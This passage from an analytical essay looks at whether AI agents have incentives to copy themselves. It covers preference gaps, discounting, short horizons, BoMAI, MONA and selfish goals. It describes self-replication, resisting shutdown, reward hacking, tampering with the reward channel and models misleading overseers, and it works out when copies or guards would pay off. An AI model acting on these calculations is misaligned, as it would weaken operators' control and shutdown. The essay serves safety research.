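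The gaps remove the agent's reason to pay for copies, whether it wants them for extra work or as insurance, but they don't stop it from making copies that cost nothing. If the cheapest hosting service automatically ran a second instance, the agent would use that service rather than pay slightly more for one that didn't. It might also save a little money by storing its weights on a badly protected server, even though that would make it easier for strangers to run them.

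Thornley accepts similar recklessness in his own proposal. One of his agents steals two dollars rather than earning one, even though stealing raises its chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. He replies that operators can then shut the agent down and retrain it. This is less reassuring if the agent copies itself, because operators may not be able to recall copies that have already spread.

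Gaps over the number of instances also leave the agent free to spend resources on helpers, such as the checking program in plan F. To prevent this, designers would have to decide which programs count as instances, even though a helper may not resemble the agent at all.

### Training an agent to have gaps

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have gaps in their preferences between lives of different lengths. The agents collected coins in small mazes, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent went through the same maze 32 times without remembering its earlier runs, and its reward shrank if it kept choosing the same length. The best policy was therefore to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time.

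Cullen and colleagues measured the randomness of this choice on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. In new mazes, the trained agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning method, while agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0. The first group also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74 per cent compared with 67 and 64 per cent. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned the same behaviour from written descriptions of mazes. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times.

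The researchers then gave the language model 100 cases in which it could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so in 47 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training. This is a large reduction, but under Thornley's theory the agent should never give up reward to resist shutdown. A rate near one half looks more like the random choice the model learned in training. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether agents trained this way also refuse to give up reward to change the odds of shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters most for copying.

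Thorstad objects that gaps make agents less useful. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in two moves, or press a button, gain three more moves and collect both coins. An agent with gaps chooses between these options at random, even if pressing the button would lead to a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss. Gaps over the number of instances would also make an agent less useful, since it wouldn't add instances when a job needed more workers, but the operators could start more themselves.

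Others doubt that the gaps would last. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, wrote that the approach needs "extremely robust generalization" and that its practicality is unclear. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps lead agents to follow strategies that are worse than others open to them. For example, someone who prefers mint with chips to plain mint might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes this. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

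Repeated choices might still turn gaps in an agent's preferences into ordinary preferences. A reply in the comments on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* argues that this wouldn't undo the proposal, because the agent already prefers not resisting shutdown to resisting it, and filling gaps doesn't reverse existing preferences. The same would apply to an agent that already preferred not to spend resources on a copy.

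Thornley expects gaps to be easier to train than full agreement with human values, partly because developers can easily see how long an agent ran and reward it accurately. The number of instances is harder to observe, because developers can count the ones on their own machines but might miss a copy the agent has hidden elsewhere. They would then reward the agent as though it had made no copies.

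## Goals that look only a short time ahead

An agent can want as much as possible and search hard for the best plan, yet count only results that come soon. This weakens its reasons to keep a backup or leave a successor. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future". But even a very short-sighted agent can have reason to make a copy that starts work within minutes.

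### Three kinds of short horizon

An agent that discounts future results gives them less weight the later they come. With a daily discount factor g between 0 and 1, it multiplies the value of a result t days away by gᵗ, which shrinks as t grows but never reaches zero. If g is 0.9, work done tomorrow counts for 90 per cent as much as the same work done today, and work done a month from now counts for about 4 per cent as much.

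A hard cut-off gives full weight to everything before a certain time and none to anything after it. The cut-off may be a fixed date, such as the end of March, or the end of a window that moves forward as time passes, such as the next ten days. As a fixed date approaches, a copy has less time to be useful, whereas with a moving window the agent always has ten days ahead of it.

An agent that cares only about the current episode also has a cut-off, but it is an event rather than a fixed time, such as the agent submitting its answer or an operator closing the session. The episode's length therefore varies from job to job, and the agent may be able to influence it. For example, an agent that earns reward for every customer it serves before the session closes has a reason to keep the session open.

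### When a copy pays for itself

Suppose a copy costs the agent c today and adds b to its utility every day from day d onwards. The discounted returns are b·gᵈ + b·gᵈ⁺¹ + b·gᵈ⁺² and so on, which add up to b·gᵈ/(1 − g). The agent should therefore make the copy if

b·gᵈ/(1 − g) > c.

With a cut-off after H days, the copy can be useful for H − d days, so the agent should make it if b(H − d) > c. The table gives the total value of a copy, before subtracting c, for three horizons.

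| Horizon | Copy pays at once | Pays after 7 days | Pays after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 10b | 4.8b | 0.42b |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 100b | 93b | 74b |
| Cut-off after 10 days | 10b | 3b | 0 |

If the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 must give up as much to make a copy as the copy returns in one day, it will accept a delay of up to 21 days before the returns begin. It would turn down a plan to build a data centre and fill it with copies, but would accept a plan to start a copy on a server that is already running. Short horizons deter slow investments, but copying software is usually quick, so they usually won't deter it.

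Short-term goals have a larger effect on the value of backups as insurance. Suppose an agent does one unit of work a day and has a 1 per cent chance each day of crashing permanently. Complete protection against crashes would be worth about 50 units to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.8 units to one with a discount factor of 0.9. The second agent has little reason to keep a backup if doing so takes more than a day's work.

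A short horizon also weakens the agent's reasons not to copy itself. Suppose a copy would double the agent's output, but the operators are certain to find it after 30 days and shut down both instances. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, working alone is worth 1,000 units and copying only 59, so the agent works alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, working alone is worth 10 units and copying 19, so the agent makes the copy. The operators would have to find the copy within six days to deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but would have almost two years if the factor were 0.999.

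A hard cut-off has the same drawback, since the agent ignores any punishment that comes after it. The agent also has no reason to shut down its copies when the period ends. An agent that cares only about March doesn't mind whether its copies keep running in April.

### Why discounting does not end expansion

Bostrom considered whether discounting would at least make an agent stop expanding eventually, again using the example of an agent that sends out self-reproducing space probes. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources can grow only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of time. Exponential discounting eventually outweighs such growth, so the present value of resources gained in the distant future approaches zero. At some point, another probe might therefore seem no longer worth sending.

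Bostrom replied that the present cost of sending the probe shrinks too. The same holds for a copy. If the agent could make one t days from now on the same terms as today, its value today would be

gᵗ × (b·gᵈ/(1 − g) − c).

The factor gᵗ makes the expression smaller but can't change its sign, so a copy is worth making in a hundred years exactly when an identical one is worth making today. Bostrom also noted that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment. The two points are compatible, because discounting can prevent an agent from starting to expand but gives it no reason to stop once it has started. It would stop if conditions changed, for example if hardware became scarce or there was less work left to do.

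A moving window works the same way, since the agent faces the same choice every day. Only a fixed date ends expansion by itself.

Software can also multiply faster than probes, at least until it runs out of hardware. If every instance makes another each day, output doubles daily, and its discounted value grows by a factor of 2g, where g is the daily discount factor. If g is 0.9, each day's discounted output is worth 1.8 times the previous day's. These values shrink only if g is below 0.5.

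### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent whose goal covers only the current episode, and presented it as an exception to instrumental convergence. They called it Boxed Myopic (short-sighted) Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI has a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its text leads to replies and rewards. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable model, given its experience so far, and chooses the actions that should earn the most reward before the episode ends. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The mentor takes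 over less often as BoMAI has less left to learn.

To leave the room, the operator has to press a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0, and a time limit ensures that every episode ends. Because no information can leave while the door is shut, BoMAI can't affect the outside world until it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. If it persuaded the operator to go home and start a copy of it on a server, the episode would be over before the copy was running, so the copy could add nothing to its reward.

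However, BoMAI has to learn that this is its situation. It might suppose that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit its experience equally well. If it believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number.

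Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying a world-model's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every extra unit of memory the model needs during an episode. This favours models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, because they need no memory to keep track of it.

A world-model is benign here if its rewards for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions during that episode. The safety theorem shows that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor would.

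The results depend on two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To ensure this, BoMAI needs so many hypotheses, including simulations of the entire world, that no real computer could run it. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence for the second assumption in a public ranking of agents on simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks. A task with three variables needed a width of 8, while two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. They did not claim to have settled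 the matter, and noted that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The safety theorem also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argued informally that BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The room is as important as the short horizon in removing BoMAI's reason to copy itself. With an internet connection, the same agent could start copies elsewhere and use their work before the episode ended. Even in the room, BoMAI is indifferent to copies outside rather than averse to them. If the operator asked for a business plan and the most convincing plan involved running BoMAI on a thousand servers, BoMAI would propose it.

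Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. One of their remedies is to put two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. They also considered whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the room unless it received a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They replied that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

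### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers can't build BoMAI, but they can shorten the horizon over which they train a model. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this with language models at Google DeepMind. MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

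Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more reward over a whole episode, so it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action only with the reward for that step. This reward combines an immediate reward with an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without waiting to see what happens.

Suppose an agent can spend its first step answering a customer, which earns a reward of 1, or copying itself, which earns nothing at first but 5 later. Ordinary training favours copying. MONA favours answering the customer if the overseer gives neither action any approval. If the overseer thinks copying is a good idea and gives it an approval of 5, MONA favours copying, so the decision about copying is left to the overseer.

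Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a hack that earns reward in a later step, but it does have an incentive to mislead the overseer now. The proof concerns the incentives that training provides. A trained model might still pursue longer plans for other reasons, or happen to take the first step of a hack because that step also looks good in the short term.

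Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. None involved copying, but in each the agent could follow a plan with the same structure as copying, in which an early step is useful only because of what it makes possible later.

In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not how thorough they were. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this held across ten runs of each method.

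In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is roughly what the MONA model averaged. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by making its summaries sound more favourable for one nationality than for the other, which the monitor did not catch. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

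In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, a simple agent on a four-by-four grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the episode. The agent could get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by good approval, did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to retrain an agent that always blocked the camera. It stopped doing so in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. This suggests that MONA might also remove a model's learned habit of copying itself, provided the overseer did not approve of copying.

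In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) partly reproduced the third experiment. Heath confirmed the following figures for agents with neural networks from the original team's published data, but did not repeat the training runs. Agents given ordinary training hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. Agents trained with MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

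In the new part of the work, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath pointed out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs were also very short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. The results don't settle whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

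### What the overseer approves of

An overseer who rewards far-sighted plans may reward copying. Farquhar and colleagues ranked ways of giving approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally. An overseer who would never start a hundred copies of the agent to answer a customer's question would not approve of the agent doing so. This test also rules out many good plans, so Farquhar and colleagues expected that overseers would often do better to judge an action's usefulness assuming the agent carries on with the job.

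An overseer might also leave the prediction to others, such as traders in a prediction market. The traders might foresee that copies would raise output and predict a high reward, without mentioning that the operators don't want copies. The least safe option is for the overseer to wait for the results and reward the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The loan experiment showed how easily results can start to influence approval again. In one version, the researchers approved each summary based on the decision a fixed, untrained model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to write summaries that nudged that model towards using nationality. Similarly, if developers judged an agent's first step by letting another system finish the job, the agent could learn to leave behind copies of itself for that system to use.

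### Copies that pay off within the horizon

An agent with BoMAI's or MONA's horizon could still have reason to copy itself if the copy helped it within that horizon. Suppose an episode lasts two hours and every instance can start another in ten minutes. The number of instances could double twelve times, so one instance could become 4,096 if it found enough hardware.

A short horizon can even give an agent a reason to copy itself. If a job takes one instance 40 hours, an agent with a week to finish it needs no copies, but an agent that cares only about what it finishes in the next eight hours needs five instances working in parallel.

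MONA measures the horizon in steps, so it doesn't limit what an agent can do within one step. If a step is one command, an agent can run a script that starts a hundred copies. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In their programming experiment, an agent could write a program containing the expected answers to the tests. They advised designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous. To prevent copying, the overseer therefore has to recognise a command that starts a copy before approving it.

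Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because developers could still detect and correct most hacks. They expected this to change as models improved, especially if models became able to copy themselves. They wrote that MONA might then be necessary but would not be sufficient.

### Work that takes longer than the horizon

Much useful work takes a long time to show results, and an agent that looks only a short time ahead may do it badly. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

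Good approval can make up for much of this loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each position, an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In Camera Dropbox, agents without any approval could do the job only with a longer horizon.

Designers can also choose a horizon of several steps, which, unlike discounting, gives full weight to rewards within it and no direct weight to later ones. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but made hacking more common. In a version of the task where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they began to hack. A safe horizon is therefore long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to complete the hack.

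There may be no time horizon that is long enough for an agent to do its task but too short for it to copy itself. An agent might need hours or days to repair a large program but only minutes to start a copy. Operators could instead divide the repair into short episodes and decide themselves, between episodes, whether to add instances. An agent that cares only about its own episode would have no reason to leave good notes for the next episode, so an overseer would have to reward the notes as soon as the agent wrote them.

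## Goals that concern only one running instance

A goal can limit whose results count, just as a horizon limits when a result has to come for an agent to want it. Imagine one chess robot with the goal "as many games won as possible" and another with the goal "I win games". They may play the same way for years, because each wants to win its current game, but they differ once they make copies. The first robot's copy wants what the first robot wants, so each gains from the other's wins. The second robot's copy also has the goal "I win games", but in the copy "I" refers to the copy. The second robot and its copy therefore have different goals, which can conflict.

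### Rivals with the same code

*Impossibility Results in AI*, by Brcic and Yampolskiy, traces this difference to the information an agent uses to calculate its reward. Two agents "mirror" each other's rewards if both calculate them the same way from shared, objective information, such as a published list of results. Copies of such an agent have the same interests, unlike self-interested clones, whose rewards depend on private information.

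Rivalry also requires something scarce. Say a chess club has ten good players who each play one game a day, and the robot beats eight of them. If a copy plays half of those opponents, the original wins only about four games. If the robot wants its own wins, the copy sets it back about four wins a day, before counting the resources needed to run the copy. If there were plenty of opponents and the copy had its own board and power supply, the original would still win eight games, and the copy would neither help nor hurt its goal.

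The second robot may still have a use for help, but an exact copy is often the wrong kind.

| Use | An exact copy that wants its own wins | A helper agent that wants the original's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Its wins don't count | Its wins don't count either, but it can find the original more opponents |
| Speed | It can calculate moves for the original, but would rather play | It calculates moves for the original |
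| Checking | It can study the original's lost games, if it gains by doing so | It studies them, and may notice mistakes the original would miss |
| Insurance | It can't replace the original, and will protect it only if that suits the copy | It can't replace the original, but it can guard and repair it |
| Continuation | None | None |

A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, suggests that a selfish agent could write a second, more powerful AI that cares about the first. The two would then share a goal that concerns only the first agent. An entirely selfish agent that gains nothing from copies can therefore still want many helpers.

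### Guarding one reward channel

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied agents that come to care about the physical channel that delivers their reward. Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

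As with BoMAI, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to make the camera record a 1.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its reward, and must plan rationally when it is uncertain. It must be able to test its hypotheses without giving up much reward, and have some way to seize control of the channel. It must also find the camera hypothesis about as plausible as the box hypothesis. Cohen thinks this last assumption fails for a program that only plays chess, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on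 Earth that scores the game.

Controlling the camera doesn't satisfy such an agent. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans. With enough power, it would leave people no energy to live on.

A copy with its own camera adds nothing to what the first camera sees. But a guard for the first camera can be valuable, and so can a supplier of electricity or spare parts. Suppose the agent receives 1 unit of reward a day and counts only reward from the next hundred days. The channel has a 1 per cent chance each day of failing permanently, and each guard divides that chance by ten.

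| Guards | Daily risk of failure | Expected reward | Gain from the last guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 62.8 | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95.1 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 99.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 99.95 | 0.45 |

If each guard reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, the agent does best with two. If guards don't reduce its reward, it always benefits from another, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps testing. A short horizon makes both guards and backups much less valuable. An agent that counted only the next five days would gain 0.13 units from the first guard and lose 1, so it wouldn't add one.

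These figures apply only if the guards are loyal, and an exact copy may not be. At first it might protect the original's camera, because all the rewards it remembers came through that camera. Its memories fit both "my reward is what that camera sees" and "my reward is what the camera connected to me sees". But it can test these hypotheses as the original tested the box and the camera, and it will find that its reward now comes through its own channel.

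The original could pay the copy for guarding by controlling the copy's reward. However, the copy would then have the same reason to seize its channel as the original had to seize its own, and it would know every method the original had worked out. If there is a probability p that the copy takes over everything on the first day and leaves the original with nothing, the first guard is worth making only if

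(1 − p) × 95.1 − c > 62.8,

where c is what the guard costs the agent. Even if c is zero, the original should refuse once p exceeds about 34 per cent. A simple program that restarts a faulty camera would be safer, since it has no goal of its own.

### When a successor becomes a threat

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) extends the usual argument about the danger of AI to argue that an AI would have reason to fear its own successors. If people should worry about creating something more capable than themselves because it may have different goals, then an AI considering improving itself should worry too.

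Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI. If it gives the new system the goal of collecting steel, the new system may take apart the hardware the first one runs on. The first AI could instead give the new system the same goal it has. But if that goal counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor. This conflict disappears if the goal counts all paperclips, regardless of which system makes them.

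Training can also create a conflict between an AI and its successor. An AI rewarded for making paperclips may come to value bending metal into the right shape, while its successor may find that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider casting a waste of metal.

Much of this doesn't apply to exact copies. A copy has the same weights and needs no new training, so it values bending metal too. It is also no more capable than the original. In a fight over one machine, the original would have roughly an even chance against a copy but would probably lose to a much improved version. Facing a thousand copies would change those odds. Salib also warns that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments sometimes do. That could happen even if the copies were allies.

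The conflict over credit still arises between an AI and its copy. If the AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends. For exact copies, the argument therefore depends mostly on whether the goal refers to the agent that holds it.

Salib expects goals that concern only one running instance to be the default. If developers rewarded a model whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip, it would learn very little, so they have to reward it for what it does itself. But that doesn't show that the resulting goal must refer to the model. If the model is the only one bending metal in its workshop, the goals "I bend metal" and "metal gets bent" earn the same reward, which makes it hard to tell from training which goal the model has learned.

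Salib considers connecting two systems to the same objective function, so that both depend on a single number stored in one place. He doubts this would make an improved successor safe, since training might lead it to care about something other than that number. An exact copy avoids this problem if the original wants that number to be high, because "my reward" then refers to the same number for both, and each has reason to protect it. If the original instead wants to be the one bending metal, sharing the number doesn't give the two a common goal.

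Rival copies might also agree not to fight. Suppose an agent earns 10 units a day alone, until it makes a copy that shares its machine. If both share fairly, each earns 6. If both grab what they can, each earns 2. If only one grabs, it earns 9 and the other earns nothing. Each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does. But if each expects the other to make the same choice, each expects 6 units from sharing and 2 from grabbing, so they share.

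Salib notes that an AI might be able to infer the plans of an exact copy. Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision theory*, discusses "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how an agent's decision is connected to others' decisions that come true if the agents hold them. Brcic and Yampolskiy are more doubtful, because such reasoning requires simple games and exactly the same conditions, and because humans have rather similar minds but still don't cooperate in this way. Copies that work on different machines and read different data will soon face different conditions.

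Creating this copy wouldn't be worthwhile even if the two always cooperated, because the original would earn 6 units instead of the 10 it earned alone. Cooperation makes the copy less of a threat, but the copy is useful only if it brings in new resources or does something for the original.

An agent that trains a helper has to make sure that the helper wants the agent to succeed, which is the same problem developers face with the agent itself. This is the part of Salib's argument that exact copies avoid. Copying is also easier than training a helper and gives the agent a partner whose abilities it knows, but if the goal is indexical, the copy works for itself. The agent might do better to hire people or existing AI systems whose loyalty depends on payment.

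### Which successor the agent expects to be

So far, the original has counted only the instance on its own machine as itself, but other views are possible. After an exact copy starts running, both instances remember being the agent that decided to make it, and each calls itself "I".

Carlsmith explains in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a model wanting a certain result in the world can leave the work to any future agent with the same goal. But if the model's reasoning depends on believing that it must survive, its idea of what counts as itself becomes much more important.

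The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon puts each half of a person's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with that person's memories and character. Parfit argued that the division is not as bad as death, because each of the two has the psychological connection to the earlier person that makes ordinary survival worth caring about. In his view, that connection is what matters, not whether either of them is identical to the earlier person.

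Different answers give a selfish agent different reasons to copy itself. For example, the agent that earns 10 units a day alone would earn 6 if it shared its machine peacefully with a copy. If it instead rented a better machine for the copy at 1 unit a day, the original would earn 9 units and the copy 15.

| The agent expects to be | Value of sharing the machine | Value of renting a better one | When it makes the copy |
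|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 6 | 9 | Never in these cases |
| Either, with even odds | 6 | 12 | Only with the better machine |
| Both, adding their rewards | 12 | 24 | In both cases |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Never |

An agent that expects to end up as either the original or a copy cares about the average payoff across all the instances. If it made nine copies on better machines, the original would pay 9 units in rent and keep 1, while each copy would earn 15, for an average of 13.6. The agent would do slightly better by moving to a better machine and leaving no instance behind, since it would then earn 14 after rent. Extra copies therefore help this agent only by raising its chance of ending up on a better machine.

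An agent that expects to be both the original and the copy, and adds their rewards together, gains from every copy that earns more reward than it takes from the others. Its goal is selfish, but it has as much reason to copy itself as the robot that wants as many games won as possible, so making its goal indexical does not limit copying.

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a plan as though it hadn't yet learned which copy it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once". The agent can add up the copies' rewards, average them, or give one copy no weight, as long as it sets the weights in advance and keeps them after learning which copy it is.

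An agent that expects to be neither of the two instances that exist after it is copied regards copying as its own end. It would avoid making a copy, and it might also try to stop its operators from making one. But the same reasoning may also apply to its future without copying. The Stanford lecture *Can you be selfish without a self?* discusses an argument with a long history in Buddhism, along with Parfit's case against the reality of the self. It quotes verses in which the Buddhist writer Shantideva considers someone who won't protect others because their suffering doesn't harm him. Shantideva replies that the person's own future suffering doesn't harm him now either, and asks why he should guard against it. An agent that doesn't identify with its successors faces the same question about the process that will be running on its machine tomorrow. If it doesn't identify with that process either,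 it has no selfish reason to guard its reward channel.

Stored backups make the choice simpler, because if a backup starts only after the original has stopped, the agent doesn't have to decide which of two running processes is itself. The backup is useful as insurance if the agent would count the restarted process as itself, but useless to it if it identifies itself with one uninterrupted process.

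### Changing the goal before the split

A selfish agent may have reason to become less selfish before it makes a copy. In an example from a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, someone is about to copy an egoist, and one of the two will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

If the egoist expects to be either with even odds, the first option has an expected value of half a unit to it and the second has an expected value of one unit, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But once the copy exists, the chooser is also an egoist and takes the single unit. The original can get the result it prefers only by changing its goal beforehand.

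Bostrom argued that agents usually have reason to keep their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that values only its own reward and follows this rule should still rewrite its goal before it is copied, because otherwise "my reward" in the copy's goal will refer to the copy's reward.

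The goal the egoist should write instead depends on which successor it expects to be. If it expects to be the original, it should replace "my reward" with a fixed description, such as "the reward of the instance on machine 7". Both instances would then serve the instance on machine 7, and the copy would protect it. If the egoist expects to be one or the other, both instances should maximise the average of their rewards. If it expects to be both, they should maximise the total. An agent that expects to be neither would gain nothing from any of these changes.

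Wei Dai described three kinds of selfish agent that behave differently when copied. The first kind cares about what it perceives, such as the number arriving at its own input. Its copy has a separate input, so the two have different interests from the start.

The second kind of agent cares about the state of the world, and its utility function includes a fixed, detailed description of the agent it favours. A copy inherits this description. If the description fits only the original, the original and the copy both serve the original. If it fits both, each cares about both.

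The third kind of agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Two copies would care about each other until they observed different things, which might happen within a second.

Wei Dai noted that agents of the first and third kinds would not endorse their own way of making decisions. The third kind, for example, could protect its present values by fixing them permanently, which would turn it into the second kind. If it does this just before somebody copies it, the fixed values cover both successors, but if the successors wait until they have seen different things, each fixes values that exclude the other.

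An agent may not have a chance to prepare for being copied. Brcic and Yampolskiy's clones arise by accident, for example when a transfer to another machine fails to delete the original, so neither clone has promised the other anything. An agent that copies itself deliberately can make arrangements first, if it can change its goal. That may be difficult for a trained model, because its goals are spread across billions of weights that, as Salib notes, nobody can easily interpret.

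The agent could more easily give the new instance different instructions, such as "work for the instance on machine 7". The new instance would be a helper agent by the definitions used here, even though it had the same weights. Its loyalty would depend on whether those instructions overrode any selfish goal that training had left in the weights.

If the agent can rewrite its goal, it removes the rivalry that made exact copies unattractive. An agent that cares only about the original would still want only enough copies to guard and supply it. But an agent that adds its successors' rewards together could now expand without fearing them.

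### Saying which instance counts

Designers might try to discourage copying by giving an agent a goal that refers only to "this instance", but they would then have to specify what "this" means. A comment on Wei Dai's post compares a reference to oneself to an address in a computer's memory. The address still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, but if you copy the address to another computer, it leads to whatever that computer has stored there.

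A fixed name avoids this problem but creates others. If the name refers to a machine, the agent has reason to resist when its operators move it to a new one. If it refers to a process number, a different program may get that number after a restart. If it refers to the agent's history up to noon, a copy made after noon shares that history and also counts as the named instance. A designer could exclude any instance that the agent had started, but operators sometimes let an agent restart itself after a crash, and the goal would then give the restarted agent no reason to continue its work.

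The agent also has to translate its goal for any helpers. An agent that wants its battery charged can't tell a helper to pursue "my battery is charged", because the helper would charge itself. It has to identify its own battery in terms the helper can use, and a serial number might be enough. But if the agent wants to play games that it finds interesting, the helper has to understand what interests the agent, which may differ from what would interest the helper in its place. The more a selfish goal depends on the details of the agent's mind, the harder it is to give that goal to a different kind of agent, and the more useful an exact copy becomes as a source of information about what the original wants.

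## Whether training confines a goal to one episode or one instance

Developers can't write a goal directly into a trained model. They reward what it does, and the model ends up with whatever goal that process produces. Training usually scores one attempt by one instance, which doesn't guarantee that the model's goal will be limited to that attempt and that instance, though we might expect it to be. A model with such a limited goal would have no reason to leave a successor running or hide a backup for later.

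### What the score leaves open

In reinforcement learning, developers usually run many instances of a model at once, each attempting a task separately. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Two goals that lead to the same actions, such as "I bend metal" and "metal gets bent", get the same score.

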